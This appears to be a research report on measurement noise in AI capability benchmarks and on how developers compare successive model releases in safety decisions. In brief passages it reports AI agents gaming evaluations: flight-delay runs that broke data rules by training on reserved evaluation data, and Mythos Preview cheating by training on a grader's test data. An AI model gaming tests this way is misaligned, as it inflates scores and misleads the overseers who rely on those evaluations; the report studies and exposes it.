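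In the flight-delay study, scores from identical agent runs had a standard deviation of 0.0107. Retraining a delivered program from scratch changed its score by about 0.0002, and the choice of test flights contributed a standard error of at least 0.0005. Nearly all the noise on this task therefore came from what the agent did, including any effects of changes on the company servers that hosted the models.

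Training is another source of variation, which rerunning a finished model cannot reveal. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained openly available models of 21 to 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek. They did one training run three times, changing only the random seed, which set the starting values of the added weights and the order of the data. The three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same 1,000 questions, whereas the choice of questions implied an error of only ±3.4 points.

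The standard deviation was 4.4 points, although three runs give only a very rough estimate of it. The low-scoring model also left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two, so formatting may explain part of its lower score. The researchers calculated that detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power would take about 11 training runs per recipe, more than they could afford.

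Capability differences caused by the training seed are noise to a developer who wants to know whether a new training method works, and a single training run of each version may not be enough to tell. An evaluator who wants to know whether the model being released is more capable than the last one should count these differences, because a lucky seed produces a model that really is better. The evaluator's question is usually the relevant one for detecting gains between released versions.

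### Noise as a design choice

Evaluators can reduce much of the noise in model comparisons by running each model more times on the same questions. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that when both models answer the same questions, run-to-run variance is usually larger than question-sampling error. Current models learn from similar data and find similar questions hard, so pairing removes much of the question-sampling error.

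HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 questions, illustrates the gain from combining the two techniques. These are Wang's approximate figures for models that solve about half the questions:

| Comparison | Smallest measured gap that is significant |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 8 points |
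| Paired, averaged over many answers | 2 to 4 points |

For 80% power, the true gap must be about 1.4 times as large, so the minimum detectable effect for the last row is roughly 3 to 6 points.

Repeated runs can help more when the models are closely related. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using SWE-bench Verified. In a paired comparison with one answer per question, the gap was 1.7 standard errors. After averaging each question's results over five neighbouring checkpoints, it was 3.5. The part of the difference's error that came from question sampling was only about a sixth as large as the part that came from run-to-run variation. Between different finished models on a mathematics benchmark, it was typically less than half as large.

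These ratios let us estimate how repeated runs would change the minimum detectable effect on a 500-question benchmark. The table gives that effect for two models that both score about 35%, using Wang's rule for the total noise.

| Answers per question, each model | Close relatives (question part one sixth) | Less similar models (question part one half) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 points | 6.0 points |
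| 10 | 2.1 points | 3.2 points |
| 36 | 1.4 points | 2.8 points |
| Unlimited | 1.0 point | 2.7 points |

For closely related models, collecting ten answers per question raises the chance of detecting a 2-point step from 16% to about 76%. This is the best evidence that better measurement would reveal many small steps. For less similar models, ten answers give a 43% chance, and even unlimited answers only about 55%. Related questions could also make small steps harder to detect. If they tripled the question-sampling error, as in Miller's most extreme case, the smallest detectable step between closely related models would be about 3 points instead of 1.

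On short tasks the cost is modest. The 60,000 coding attempts used 25.6 billion tokens, or about 430,000 each, so 36 runs on 500 tasks would take about 7.7 billion tokens per model. Together, the two self-hosted models needed 3,500 GPU hours, which extrapolates to about 1,600 hours for those runs on a model of that size. A large developer can easily afford this at every release. In the flight-delay study, 21 runs of each model would cost about $210 at list prices, almost all of it for the larger model.

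Long tasks are harder to repeat many times. The same 7.7 billion tokens would cover only 77 attempts at AISI's simulated network attack, which has a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. In the laboratory-prediction benchmark, the slowest configuration took a median of 3.6 hours per task, so nine passes through the 100 public tasks would take over 3,000 hours of agent time. Developers can run attempts in parallel, so money is a bigger constraint than time, but the expense is hard to justify for every version when new ones arrive every few weeks.

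Good long tasks are also scarce. Wang notes that Terminal-Bench, a widely used test of agents working at a command line, has fewer than 100 tasks. With a fifth as many questions, every figure in the table above would be about 2.2 times larger, including those for unlimited answers.

Some errors do not shrink with repetition. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka drew their test flights from 2006, the same year as the data on which the agents had tuned their programs. When they scored the same programs on flights from 2007, the larger model's advantage fell from 0.0091 to 0.0027, and detecting the smaller advantage would have taken about 82 runs of each model. More runs scored on 2006 flights would not have revealed that most of the gain was specific to that year. Similarly, a gain measured precisely on a benchmark may not carry over to other work, and the choice of benchmarks adds its own error.

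Rule-breaking can also inflate average scores. In the part of the flight-delay study that measured noise, 10 of 312 runs broke the data rules, for example by training on labelled data reserved for evaluation, and these included the seven highest-scoring runs. For one kind of agent software with the smaller model, counting its five rule-breaking runs raised the average by 0.0048, about half the gain from the planned upgrade. Repeating the runs would only have measured the inflated average more precisely. The researchers found the problem by tracing how each delivered program used the data and reading every suspicious case.

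Averaging also changes what the test measures. If one model answers each question correctly 60% of the time and another 61%, enough repetition will make the difference statistically significant, even if it matters little. In an example from Wang, one model has a 10% chance of solving each problem in a set on any attempt, while another always solves half of them and never solves the rest. The second model has the higher average, but given many attempts and a reliable way to check answers, the first can solve every problem. Attackers can often try again, so the average may be the wrong score to compare for dangerous capabilities.

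### Chosen pairs and consecutive releases

These experiments measure noise much better than they measure typical gains between versions. The three coding models came from different developers, except that one was a fine-tuned version of another. The planned upgrade in the flight-delay study was between two sizes of the same model, and Potatmitis and colleagues chose their models to cover many providers. Researchers select pairs like these to answer their own questions, so the gaps between them are poor evidence of how much a developer's models improve from one release to the next.

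The most useful missing number is the ratio of question-sampling error to run-to-run variance for consecutive releases. Wang's figure of one sixth comes from two training runs that shared a starting point. The figure may be similar for a release that adds training to the previous model, but closer to one half for one built on a new base model. On 500 questions, this difference could determine whether ten repeats are enough to detect a 2-point gain.

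Developers could calculate the ratio from their question-by-question records if each version answered every question at least twice. Outsiders would have to rerun both models.

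## Published scores across successive releases

METR and Epoch AI publish capability estimates with error bars for long series of released models. These estimates show how large the actual steps between releases are compared with the noise.

### Time horizons

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, gives each model the same set of software tasks and records how long skilled people take on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the next stage. For each model METR fits a curve of the chance of success against human working time, and the 50% time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these values for four leading models of 2025:

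| Model | Released | Horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 |

Horizons grow multiplicatively, so it is natural to measure them in doublings (base-2 logarithms). The 95% interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is log₂(106/32) = 1.73 doublings wide. A 95% interval spans 3.92 standard errors, so the standard error is 0.44 doublings. The same calculation gives 0.37 for o3. The gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3 is log₂(121/60) = 1.01 doublings, and if the two errors are independent, its standard error is √(0.44² + 0.37²) = 0.57. This gives z = 1.8, just short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level.

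| Comparison | Gain in doublings | Standard error | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3 | 1.01 | 0.57 | 1.8 | 0.08 |
| o3 to GPT-5 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 1.3 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.44 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 | 2.42 | 0.69 | 3.5 | 0.0005 |

As in the AISI results, no single step between releases is significant, but the total gain clearly is. METR's intervals extend further above the estimates than below them, but using only the upper half of the older model's interval and the lower half of the newer model's gives nearly the same z values: 1.8, 1.4 and 0.8 for the steps and 3.9 for the total.

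At a standard error of 0.64 doublings, the minimum detectable effect is about 1.8 doublings, or a 3.4-fold increase in the horizon. METR estimated that the horizon doubled every 89 days for models since 2024 and every 131 days for models since 2023. At those rates, a 3.4-fold increase takes five to eight months, but Anthropic has released Opus versions six to eleven weeks apart since Opus 4.5.

The intervals are wide because few tasks lie near any one model's limit. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) points out that only about 230 tasks cover the range from one second to more than 20 hours. In the January suite, 31 tasks were eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on only five of them, relying on estimates for the rest.

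The test above is too strict in one respect. METR's intervals include variation from the choice of tasks as well as from repeated runs, but all four models attempted the same tasks, and an unusually easy set would raise every model's horizon together. When METR ran five models on two software platforms, o3's horizon was 94 minutes on one and 78 on the other, and GPT-4o's was 9.2 and 6.0. Treated as independent, those gaps have z-scores of 0.4 and 0.8, but a paired test across task scores found both models significantly better on the first platform.

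Pairing would help less when comparing different models than when comparing a model with itself. The step to o3 would become significant if the errors of the two horizons correlated at 0.2, the step to GPT-5 at 0.6, and the step to Opus 4.5 only at 0.84. A paired test would probably detect the first step and might detect the second. METR has published its data, so anyone could run the test.

The series also alternates between developers, and o3, which comes from OpenAI, did not replace Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Among Anthropic's models in the same table, the increase from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4 (101 minutes) has a z-score of 1.3, and the increase from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 has a z-score of 2.5. The second increase is significant, but those models are six months apart, and METR did not re-estimate Opus 4.1, which came between them, on the new tasks.

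A doubling may not represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data with a flexible curve instead of a straight line. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The four models here all start from an hour or more, where the relation is close to a straight line, so their steps can be compared fairly with each other, but not with the much larger rise from GPT-4's 3.6 minutes.

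METR later corrected some of its estimates. It considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the same test can't yet be applied to the newest models.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation, avoids the shortage of hard tasks by combining many benchmarks into one capability index. Its method resembles item response theory, which educational testers use to compare pupils who sat different exams. A question's difficulty and a pupil's ability are placed on the same scale, and the chance of a right answer depends on the distance between them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply this to whole benchmarks:

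$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. When $\alpha_b = 1$, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, two units 88%, four units 98% and five units 99%.

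A computer searches for the values of $C$, $D$ and $\alpha$ that best reproduce the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs of model and benchmark. The fit does not use release dates, so it does not assume that capability rises over time.

The formula also shows why capability gains are hard to detect on an easy benchmark. One unit of capability adds 23 points to a score near 50% but only about one point near the top. Noise also shrinks near the top, but more slowly, so detecting the same small gain takes about 5 times as many questions at a score of 95% as at 50%, and about 25 times as many at 99%.

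Epoch AI publishes the index with 90% intervals, which span 3.29 standard errors. The index is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The September 2026 table includes every version in Anthropic's Opus line from Opus 4 to Opus 5, so it is better evidence on consecutive releases than METR's series. Each gain and z-score below compares a version with the one before it, again assuming independent errors.

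| Version | Released | Index | Gain | Standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 143.0 | | | |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 144.4 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 150.0 | 5.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 155.0 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 155.9 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 157.7 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
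| Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 161.6 | 3.9 | 2.2 | 1.8 |

Two of the six steps are significant, and both remain so after a correction for six tests. The experiments with large token budgets did not settle whether an evaluator could have detected the change from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 alone, but an evaluator using this index could have. None of the next three steps is significant on its own, although together they add 6.6 points (z = 3.3). An evaluator who compared each version only with the previous one would therefore have found no significant gain between February and July 2026.

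OpenAI's main line, excluding the coding model GPT-5.3 Codex, looks similar. GPT-5.1 scored 0.4 points below GPT-5. The next steps, to GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, have z-scores of 3.0, 2.1, 1.1 and 1.0. The total gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol has a z-score of 6.4. The step to GPT-5.4 would not be significant after correcting for five tests.

Across the whole industry, the record score rose from 126.2 (120.8 to 130.1) for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 162.5 (159.3 to 165.8) for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Epoch marks 23 models as the best of their kind at release, counting reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, separately from the rest. Only 18 of the 23 set an overall record. The 17 steps between those records add 36.3 points, an average of 2.1 each. Only the steps to o1-mini and then to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning models, are significant,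 and each added more than 6 points.

A model joins a record list only by scoring above the previous record, so every step on the list is a gain. The unbroken run of gains is therefore not evidence of improvement, but the total gain is very strong evidence, with z above 10. For the latest records, the standard error of a gap is about 2.4 points, so the minimum detectable effect is about 6.7 points. Epoch estimates progress since September 2024 at 14 points a year, so a gain of that size takes nearly six months, close to the lower end of the range for METR's horizons.

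Independence is again a rough assumption. Epoch fixes two models at exactly 130 and 150, so any error in the stretch of the scale moves all the models far above 150 together. This shared error cancels in the gap between neighbouring models, so the z values for recent steps are probably too low. Epoch already refits the index on 500 bootstrap samples (random resamplings of the data) to estimate its trend. Calculating the gap between two versions in each refit would be a better test than comparing their separate intervals.

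Epoch AI warns that new results can shift values even for models whose own scores have not changed. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, an earlier edition, placed Gemini 3 Pro two points above GPT-5.2, but the September table has GPT-5.2 slightly ahead. Over the same period, GPT-4's interval narrowed from 18 points to 9. This gives some support to the claim that better measurement would show more steps, though changes in method may account for part of the narrowing.

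Epoch's index is already more precise than METR's time horizons. When the index launched, 5 points roughly matched one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, the standard errors in the Opus table are 0.3 to 0.4 doublings, compared with 0.6 to 0.7 for METR's steps. However, the two series aren't independent. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates account for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons.

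### Gaps on a leaderboard

Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, asked how many neighbouring places on a leaderboard are really different. The paper used nine models' scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions, which Meta reported in 2024 with its Llama 3 models. The scores range from 69.4% to 89.9%. Nine models make 36 pairs, so Chandrahas used Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on.

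Three of the eight gaps between neighbours were not significant after the correction. These were the smallest gaps, at 1.3, 1.0 and 0.8 points, and each had an adjusted p-value of 0.065.

This is weaker evidence than it seems that steps between versions are undetectable. Each of the three unresolved gaps would be significant if tested alone, with p-values between about 0.02 and 0.03. Chandrahas also had only the average scores, so the test was unpaired, and a paired test would probably separate more of the models. If the same nine scores had come from 500 questions, though, only the two largest gaps, 6.2 and 5.7 points, would be significant, even without a correction. Neighbours on a leaderboard are also seldom successive versions. For example, one of the unresolved gaps is between GPT-3.5 Turbo and the smallest Llama 3 model.

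A leaderboard can show a clear gain over a model's previous version but no clear lead over a sister model. Artificial Analysis (2026), which independently tests new models, measured Claude Fable 5.1 on an office-work benchmark scored by Elo, the rating system used in chess. Fable 5.1 scored 130 points above Fable 5, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 68% of direct comparisons. Its lead over Opus 5, released five weeks earlier, was within the confidence interval.

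### Changes beneath a steady average

A small change in the average score can hide large changes on individual questions. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) tested two pairs of small open models on 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test, asking each question ten times. The average rose from 37.0% to 38.6% between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and from 44.9% to 47.7% between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3.

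Cacioli then classified each question with the reliable change index, which clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient has improved. The index divides a change in score by its standard error and counts the change as reliable if the result exceeds 1.96. For the Qwen pair, scores improved reliably on 306 questions and got worse on 254. These gains and losses mostly cancelled, leaving the 2.8-point gain. On most of the other questions, both models were always right or always wrong. The losses clustered by subject. Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and Qwen 3 at law, while each improved in the other three subjects tested.

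The index overcounts on questions of medium difficulty because it applies one noise level to all questions. If two models each have a 50% chance on a question, their totals out of ten differ by two or more about half the time, and the index counts a difference of two as reliable. Cacioli's check against chance does not resolve this problem. Its thresholds of 229 and 299 questions match those expected if each changed question were equally likely to go up or down, so it seems to test whether gains outnumber losses. The counts of changed questions for Llama are also inconsistent, with 426 in one place and 591 in another.

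Most of the changes in the Qwen pair are nonetheless real. Of the 652 questions where a change was possible, about 470 changed by at least four answers in ten, and chance alone would explain at most about 75 of these.

These figures also give a rough estimate of the ratio of question-sampling error to run-to-run noise between consecutive releases, which the rerun experiments left open. For the Qwen pair, the squared change in success rate on a question averages at least 0.16 across all 2,000 questions, after removing noise. Based on Cacioli's reliability figures, the run-to-run variance of one answer is about 0.04, summed over the two models. In standard errors, question-sampling error is therefore about twice as large as run-to-run noise. For the Llama pair, the ratio is at least 0.7. Wang's ratios were one sixth for two checkpoints of one training run and less than half for different finished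 models.

If that held generally, repeated runs would reveal few additional steps. For the Qwen pair, going from one answer per question to an unlimited number would lower the minimum detectable effect only from about 2.8 to 2.5 points. But these small models give the same answer every time to most questions on this multiple-choice test. Coding agents vary far more between attempts, so repetition should help more with them.

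Even so, 2,000 questions were enough to detect both updates. The Qwen gain is about three standard errors, and the Llama gain is between 2.2 and 2.8. But a user could not tell from a significant average gain that the new version had become worse at physics.

### Steps that one test shows plainly

Some gains are large enough to detect with simple statistics. CyberGym is a benchmark of 1,507 tasks in which a model must reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported scores of 0.83 for that model, 0.67 for Opus 4.6 and 0.65 for Sonnet 4.6, with one attempt per task. The gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so z is about 10. Even if correlation between related tasks tripled the standard error, z would be above 3. The gap between Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 has a z of about 1.2,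 which is too small to distinguish from noise.

Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are also the two models that AISI's ten attempts at a simulated attack could not separate. Only the test differed, which makes this pair the best single example for the view that better measurement would reveal capability gains that now look like noise.

Large numbers of attempts can mislead, though. Anthropic also tested whether its models could exploit flaws in Firefox, with five attempts from each of 50 starting points. Mythos Preview did far better than Opus 4.6, but almost all its successes used the same two bugs, so the 250 attempts amounted to far fewer than 250 independent tests. On Cybench, a set of older security puzzles, Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges on every attempt, so that benchmark, like AISI's longest time-horizon tasks, is now too easy.

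A gain between releases is easier to see when the benchmark's difficulty matches the models' capability. *A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the trade-off in writing a benchmark of 1,000 questions. Questions of similar difficulty detect small changes over a narrow range of capability, while questions of mixed difficulty cover a wide range but detect less at each point. A benchmark that happens to match the newest models can therefore show a jump where an index shows a modest rise.

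ARC-AGI-3 seems to be such a case. It consists of interactive environments that a model has to work out for itself, and people solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gave Opus 4.6 a score of 0.50% in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) and Opus 5 a score of 30.16% in *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Opus 5 came three releases after Opus 4.6, so at least one of those releases must have added about 10 points or more. None of the three steps was significant on Epoch's index.

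The composite scores also showed little of the difference. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Opus 5 led Fable 5 by only 61 to 60 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and its widest lead came on a test of learning in unfamiliar environments.

Such scores depend on the test software as well as the model. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports 62.7% for that model with the standard software and 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own features for managing long contexts. This 37-point difference from software alone is larger than the whole gain from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.

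A benchmark chosen afterwards because it shows the largest gain will also exaggerate the step, unless the gain is as extreme as the one on CyberGym. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a more ordinary gain on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 72.6% for the new model. With one attempt per task, and without pairing the results by task, a gap of that size is statistically significant only if the benchmark has more than about 340 independent tasks. The new model also needed roughly 40 minutes per task instead of 75, an improvement the score doesn't measure.

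Most releases do not seem to bring an unmistakable jump in capabilities. On Epoch's index, four of the 11 steps between successive releases in the Opus and GPT-5 lines are statistically significant, or three after correction. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as "a larger jump in capabilities than most previous model releases", while Artificial Analysis described Google's Gemini 4 Neon, in November 2026, as a small gain over Gemini 4 Carbon.

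That share is weak evidence about whether progress comes in jumps. The average step in the Opus line is 3.1 points, with a standard error of about 1.75. If all six steps had been exactly that size, each would have had a 42% chance of being significant, so we would expect two or three significant steps, close to the two observed.

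## Release decisions that rest on comparison with an earlier model

A developer has to decide whether a new version is safe to release even when it can't detect a gain over the last one. It explains its decision in a system card, a document published with the model, often by comparing the new model with one it has already assessed. If the earlier model was safe enough and the new one is no more capable, the new one is probably safe enough too. This argument depends on which earlier model the developer chooses for comparison and on how well its tests can rule out a gain.

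### Eight releases in seven months

Anthropic judges each model against thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its rules on catastrophic risk. A model crosses the CB-2 threshold if it can substitute for the scarce experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons. Another threshold concerns models that could replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI research. The table gives the main comparison Anthropic made for each of eight releases in 2026.

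| Date | New model | Compared with | Anthropic's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Significantly more capable |
| 28 May | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Does not advance the frontier |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Only modestly better on cyber tasks |
| 30 June | Sonnet 5 | Mythos 5 | Weaker on every automated AI research test |
| 24 July | Opus 5 | Fable 5 | Not more capable overall |
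| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5 | Equal or better on cyber tasks |
| 22 September | Opus 5.5 | Mythos 5.1 | Modest differences on biology, equal or slightly better on AI research |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 | The previous frontier | Higher general capabilities |

For Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, Anthropic compared the new model with a stronger one. This is better than comparing each Opus with the last, because a weaker model can't be more dangerous than the reference through capability alone. Anthropic placed Opus 4.8 between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, and substantially behind Mythos Preview on cyber tasks. That gap was wide enough for the comparison to hold despite a large measurement error.

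However, the reference model kept getting more capable. Twelve days after Opus 4.8 came out, Anthropic released Mythos 5, which became the reference for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. Anthropic found Opus 5 substantially stronger than Opus 4.8 across the board, but not more capable overall than Fable 5. The gain over Opus 4.8 did not affect the main safety argument, because a stronger model had come out in between.

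Any drift therefore has to show up in the comparisons between one frontier model and the next, and in these Anthropic doesn't describe the new model as weaker than the old one. It described Mythos 5 as only modestly above Mythos Preview on cyber tasks. It found that Mythos 5.1 met or exceeded Mythos 5 on those tasks, and that Opus 5.5 met or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation Anthropic reported. None of these findings puts an upper limit on the total gain from Mythos Preview to Opus 5.5, and "modestly above" and "meets or exceeds" don't give sizes that could be added up.

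Cyber capability in the Opus line rose quickly over this period. In July, Anthropic judged Opus 5 substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting software flaws. Sixty days later, Opus 5's successor was at least level with Mythos 5.1. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also found a large gain between Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2. One of its engineers told Help Net Security that the newer model roughly doubled the older one's vulnerability-discovery figures, although the two worked in separate scanning campaigns and earlier rounds had already removed the easier bugs.

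### What the biology comparisons rest on

A decision to clear a model because it is no more capable than an earlier one is only as reliable as the assessment of the earlier model. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross the CB-2 threshold, but said this was much less clear than for previous models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced threat actors. In July, it cleared Opus 5 partly because it considered Mythos 5 the stronger model. Opus 5 had matched Mythos 5 on the automated biology tests, and slightly beaten it on some, so Anthropic based that ranking on other evidence. If Mythos 5 did cross the threshold, the comparison does little to justify clearing Opus 5.

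The comparison for Opus 5.5 has stronger support. Anthropic reported that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the biology tests and had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in the earlier model. The second finding rests on a fixed requirement rather than a previous score, so a model that still has a disqualifying weakness remains below the threshold even if modest gains have accumulated over many earlier versions.

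Anthropic asked experts to work on two demanding scenarios with Mythos 5.2's help. According to results quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. This is a 79% rise in seven weeks, but such estimates are probably noisy, and the quoted results have no error bars. No submission has yet scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility. On that evidence, thezvi agreed that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the threshold, but complained that Anthropic hadn't explained what higher number would have.

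The threshold changed as well as the reference. Until the spring, CB-2 covered systems that could significantly help threat actors to make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Between the releases of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, Anthropic reworded it to require that a model be able to substitute for one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic called this a clarification and argued that its earlier judgements would hold under either wording. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi called the new threshold strictly harder to cross.

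"Strictly" is too strong, because the new wording also lowers the bar for damage, from far beyond COVID-19 to comparable with it. But the capability requirement is clearly higher. Anthropic's June finding about well-resourced threat actors would have been close to the old threshold if the weapons were destructive enough. "Does not cross CB-2" therefore meant something different in June than in April. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also lists an updated threshold for automated AI research.

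### Research tasks that stopped separating models

Anthropic used to run a suite of automated research tasks as a rule-out test. If a model failed them, it lacked skills that it would probably need to speed up AI research much. In the card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic published these scores for three successive models:

| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
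| Kernel optimisation (best speed-up) | 252× | 190× | 399× | 300× |
| Time-series forecasting (error, lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.8 | 4.55 | 5.3 |
| Language-model training (average speed-up) | 16.5× | 34× | 51.9× | 4× |
| Four-legged robot control (highest score) | 19.48 | 20.96 | 30.87 | 12 |
| Writing a compiler (pass rate on complex tests) | 69.4% | 65.8% | 77.2% | 90% |
| Internal suite 2 | 0.604 | 0.612 | 0.65 | 0.6 |

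The thresholds for kernels, forecasting and the compiler correspond to about 40 hours of skilled human work, and the training and robot control thresholds to 4 to 8 hours. Mythos Preview passed every threshold except the compiler one. Anthropic concluded that the suite no longer provides evidence that models fall short of the capabilities that worry the company. Anthropic published the scores only to compare model generations, and did not use them in its decision under the RSP.

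The table is close to useless for comparing Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6, since three scores improved and three got worse. Yet the upgrade was one of only two in the Opus line that Epoch's capability index could detect, so the six research tasks did not clearly show a real gain of about 5 index points.

Mythos Preview outperformed Opus 4.6 in all six rows. If each row were equally likely to favor either model, all six would favor the same one about 3% of the time. This is fair evidence of a gain and needs no error bars, but it depends on the software used with the older model. Opus 4.6 reached 190× on the kernel task with the standard software and 427× with an experimental set-up. With the higher figure, Opus 4.6 leads on that row, and a split at least as lopsided as five to one would occur by chance 22% of the time.

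Changing the software multiplied Opus 4.6's score by 2.2, slightly more than the 2.1-fold gap between the two models under the standard software. The score rose from 190×, below the 200× that Anthropic equates with 8 hours of human work, to 427×, well past the score it equates with 40 hours.

On internal suite 2, Opus 4.5 scored 0.604, just above the threshold of 0.6. If the suite consisted of independent tasks marked right or wrong, it would need nearly 60,000 of them to show that the model was above the threshold. Detecting the larger step to Mythos Preview, 0.038, would take about 1,240 tasks in an unpaired comparison. Anthropic gives neither the number of tasks nor a standard error, so readers can't tell whether any of the three models differs from the others or from the threshold.

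Some rows report the best attempt instead of the average, and the best of a set of noisy attempts improves as the number of attempts grows. In an example from Anthropic's card, Mythos Preview ran about 160 more experiments while optimising a program, most of them on identical code, and recorded a time of 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although the stable median was about 7.58.

Choosing the best checkpoint has a similar effect. For Sonnet 5's biology tests, Anthropic ran several checkpoints and reported the highest score for each test, which is sensible for estimating a ceiling. If five checkpoints were equally capable and a score had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest of the five would be about 1.7 points too high on average, and the higher of two would be 0.8 points too high. Comparing a model tested at five checkpoints with an equally capable model tested at two would therefore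 show an average gap of about a point.

Anthropic was careful with other parts of the comparison. It found a bug that had limited models to a shorter context than they could use, and reran Opus 4.6 with the bug fixed. It also excluded attempts in which Mythos Preview had cheated, for instance by training its forecasting program on the grader's test data.

Because the suite was saturated, Anthropic based its decision on AI research mainly on a qualitative judgement that Mythos Preview did not seem close to replacing senior staff. It also surveyed 18 people at the company, one of whom thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. If those 18 were a random sample, the confidence interval on that share would run from almost zero to 27%. A survey of this size could not detect a small change between releases.

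### Showing that a model is not more capable

Failing to find a gain is much easier than showing that there isn't one. On Epoch's index, Opus 5 scored 161.6 and Fable 5 scored 162.5, which fits Anthropic's finding that Opus 5 was not more capable overall. The standard error of such a gap is about 2.4 points, so the confidence interval runs from Opus 5 being 5.6 points worse to 3.8 points better. The index therefore can't rule out that Opus 5 leads by 3.8 points, about three quarters of the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. To rule that out, an evaluator would need an equivalence test, which drug regulators have long relied on.

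Anthropic's descriptions often stop short of such a test. In the summary of the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic mentions a margin of error for election-integrity results but gives no interval for the comparisons described as "differed only modestly" or "at or slightly above". The Mythos Preview card plots individual attempts at the RNA sequence-design test, except those that scored below the human median, so readers can at least see most of the spread. The notable exception is the slope ratio in the Fable 5.2 card, which is Anthropic's estimate of recent progress relative to the earlier rate. Its 95% confidence interval includes the threshold of 2.

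A short time limit, like a tight token budget, can hide a difference between models. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, Opus 5 was close to Mythos 5 on two tests of exploiting software flaws when both had two hours, but fell behind when both had six. Here the short limit hid the older model's advantage, but if a new model's advantage appeared only on long attempts, a short test would wrongly rate it as no more capable than the reference.

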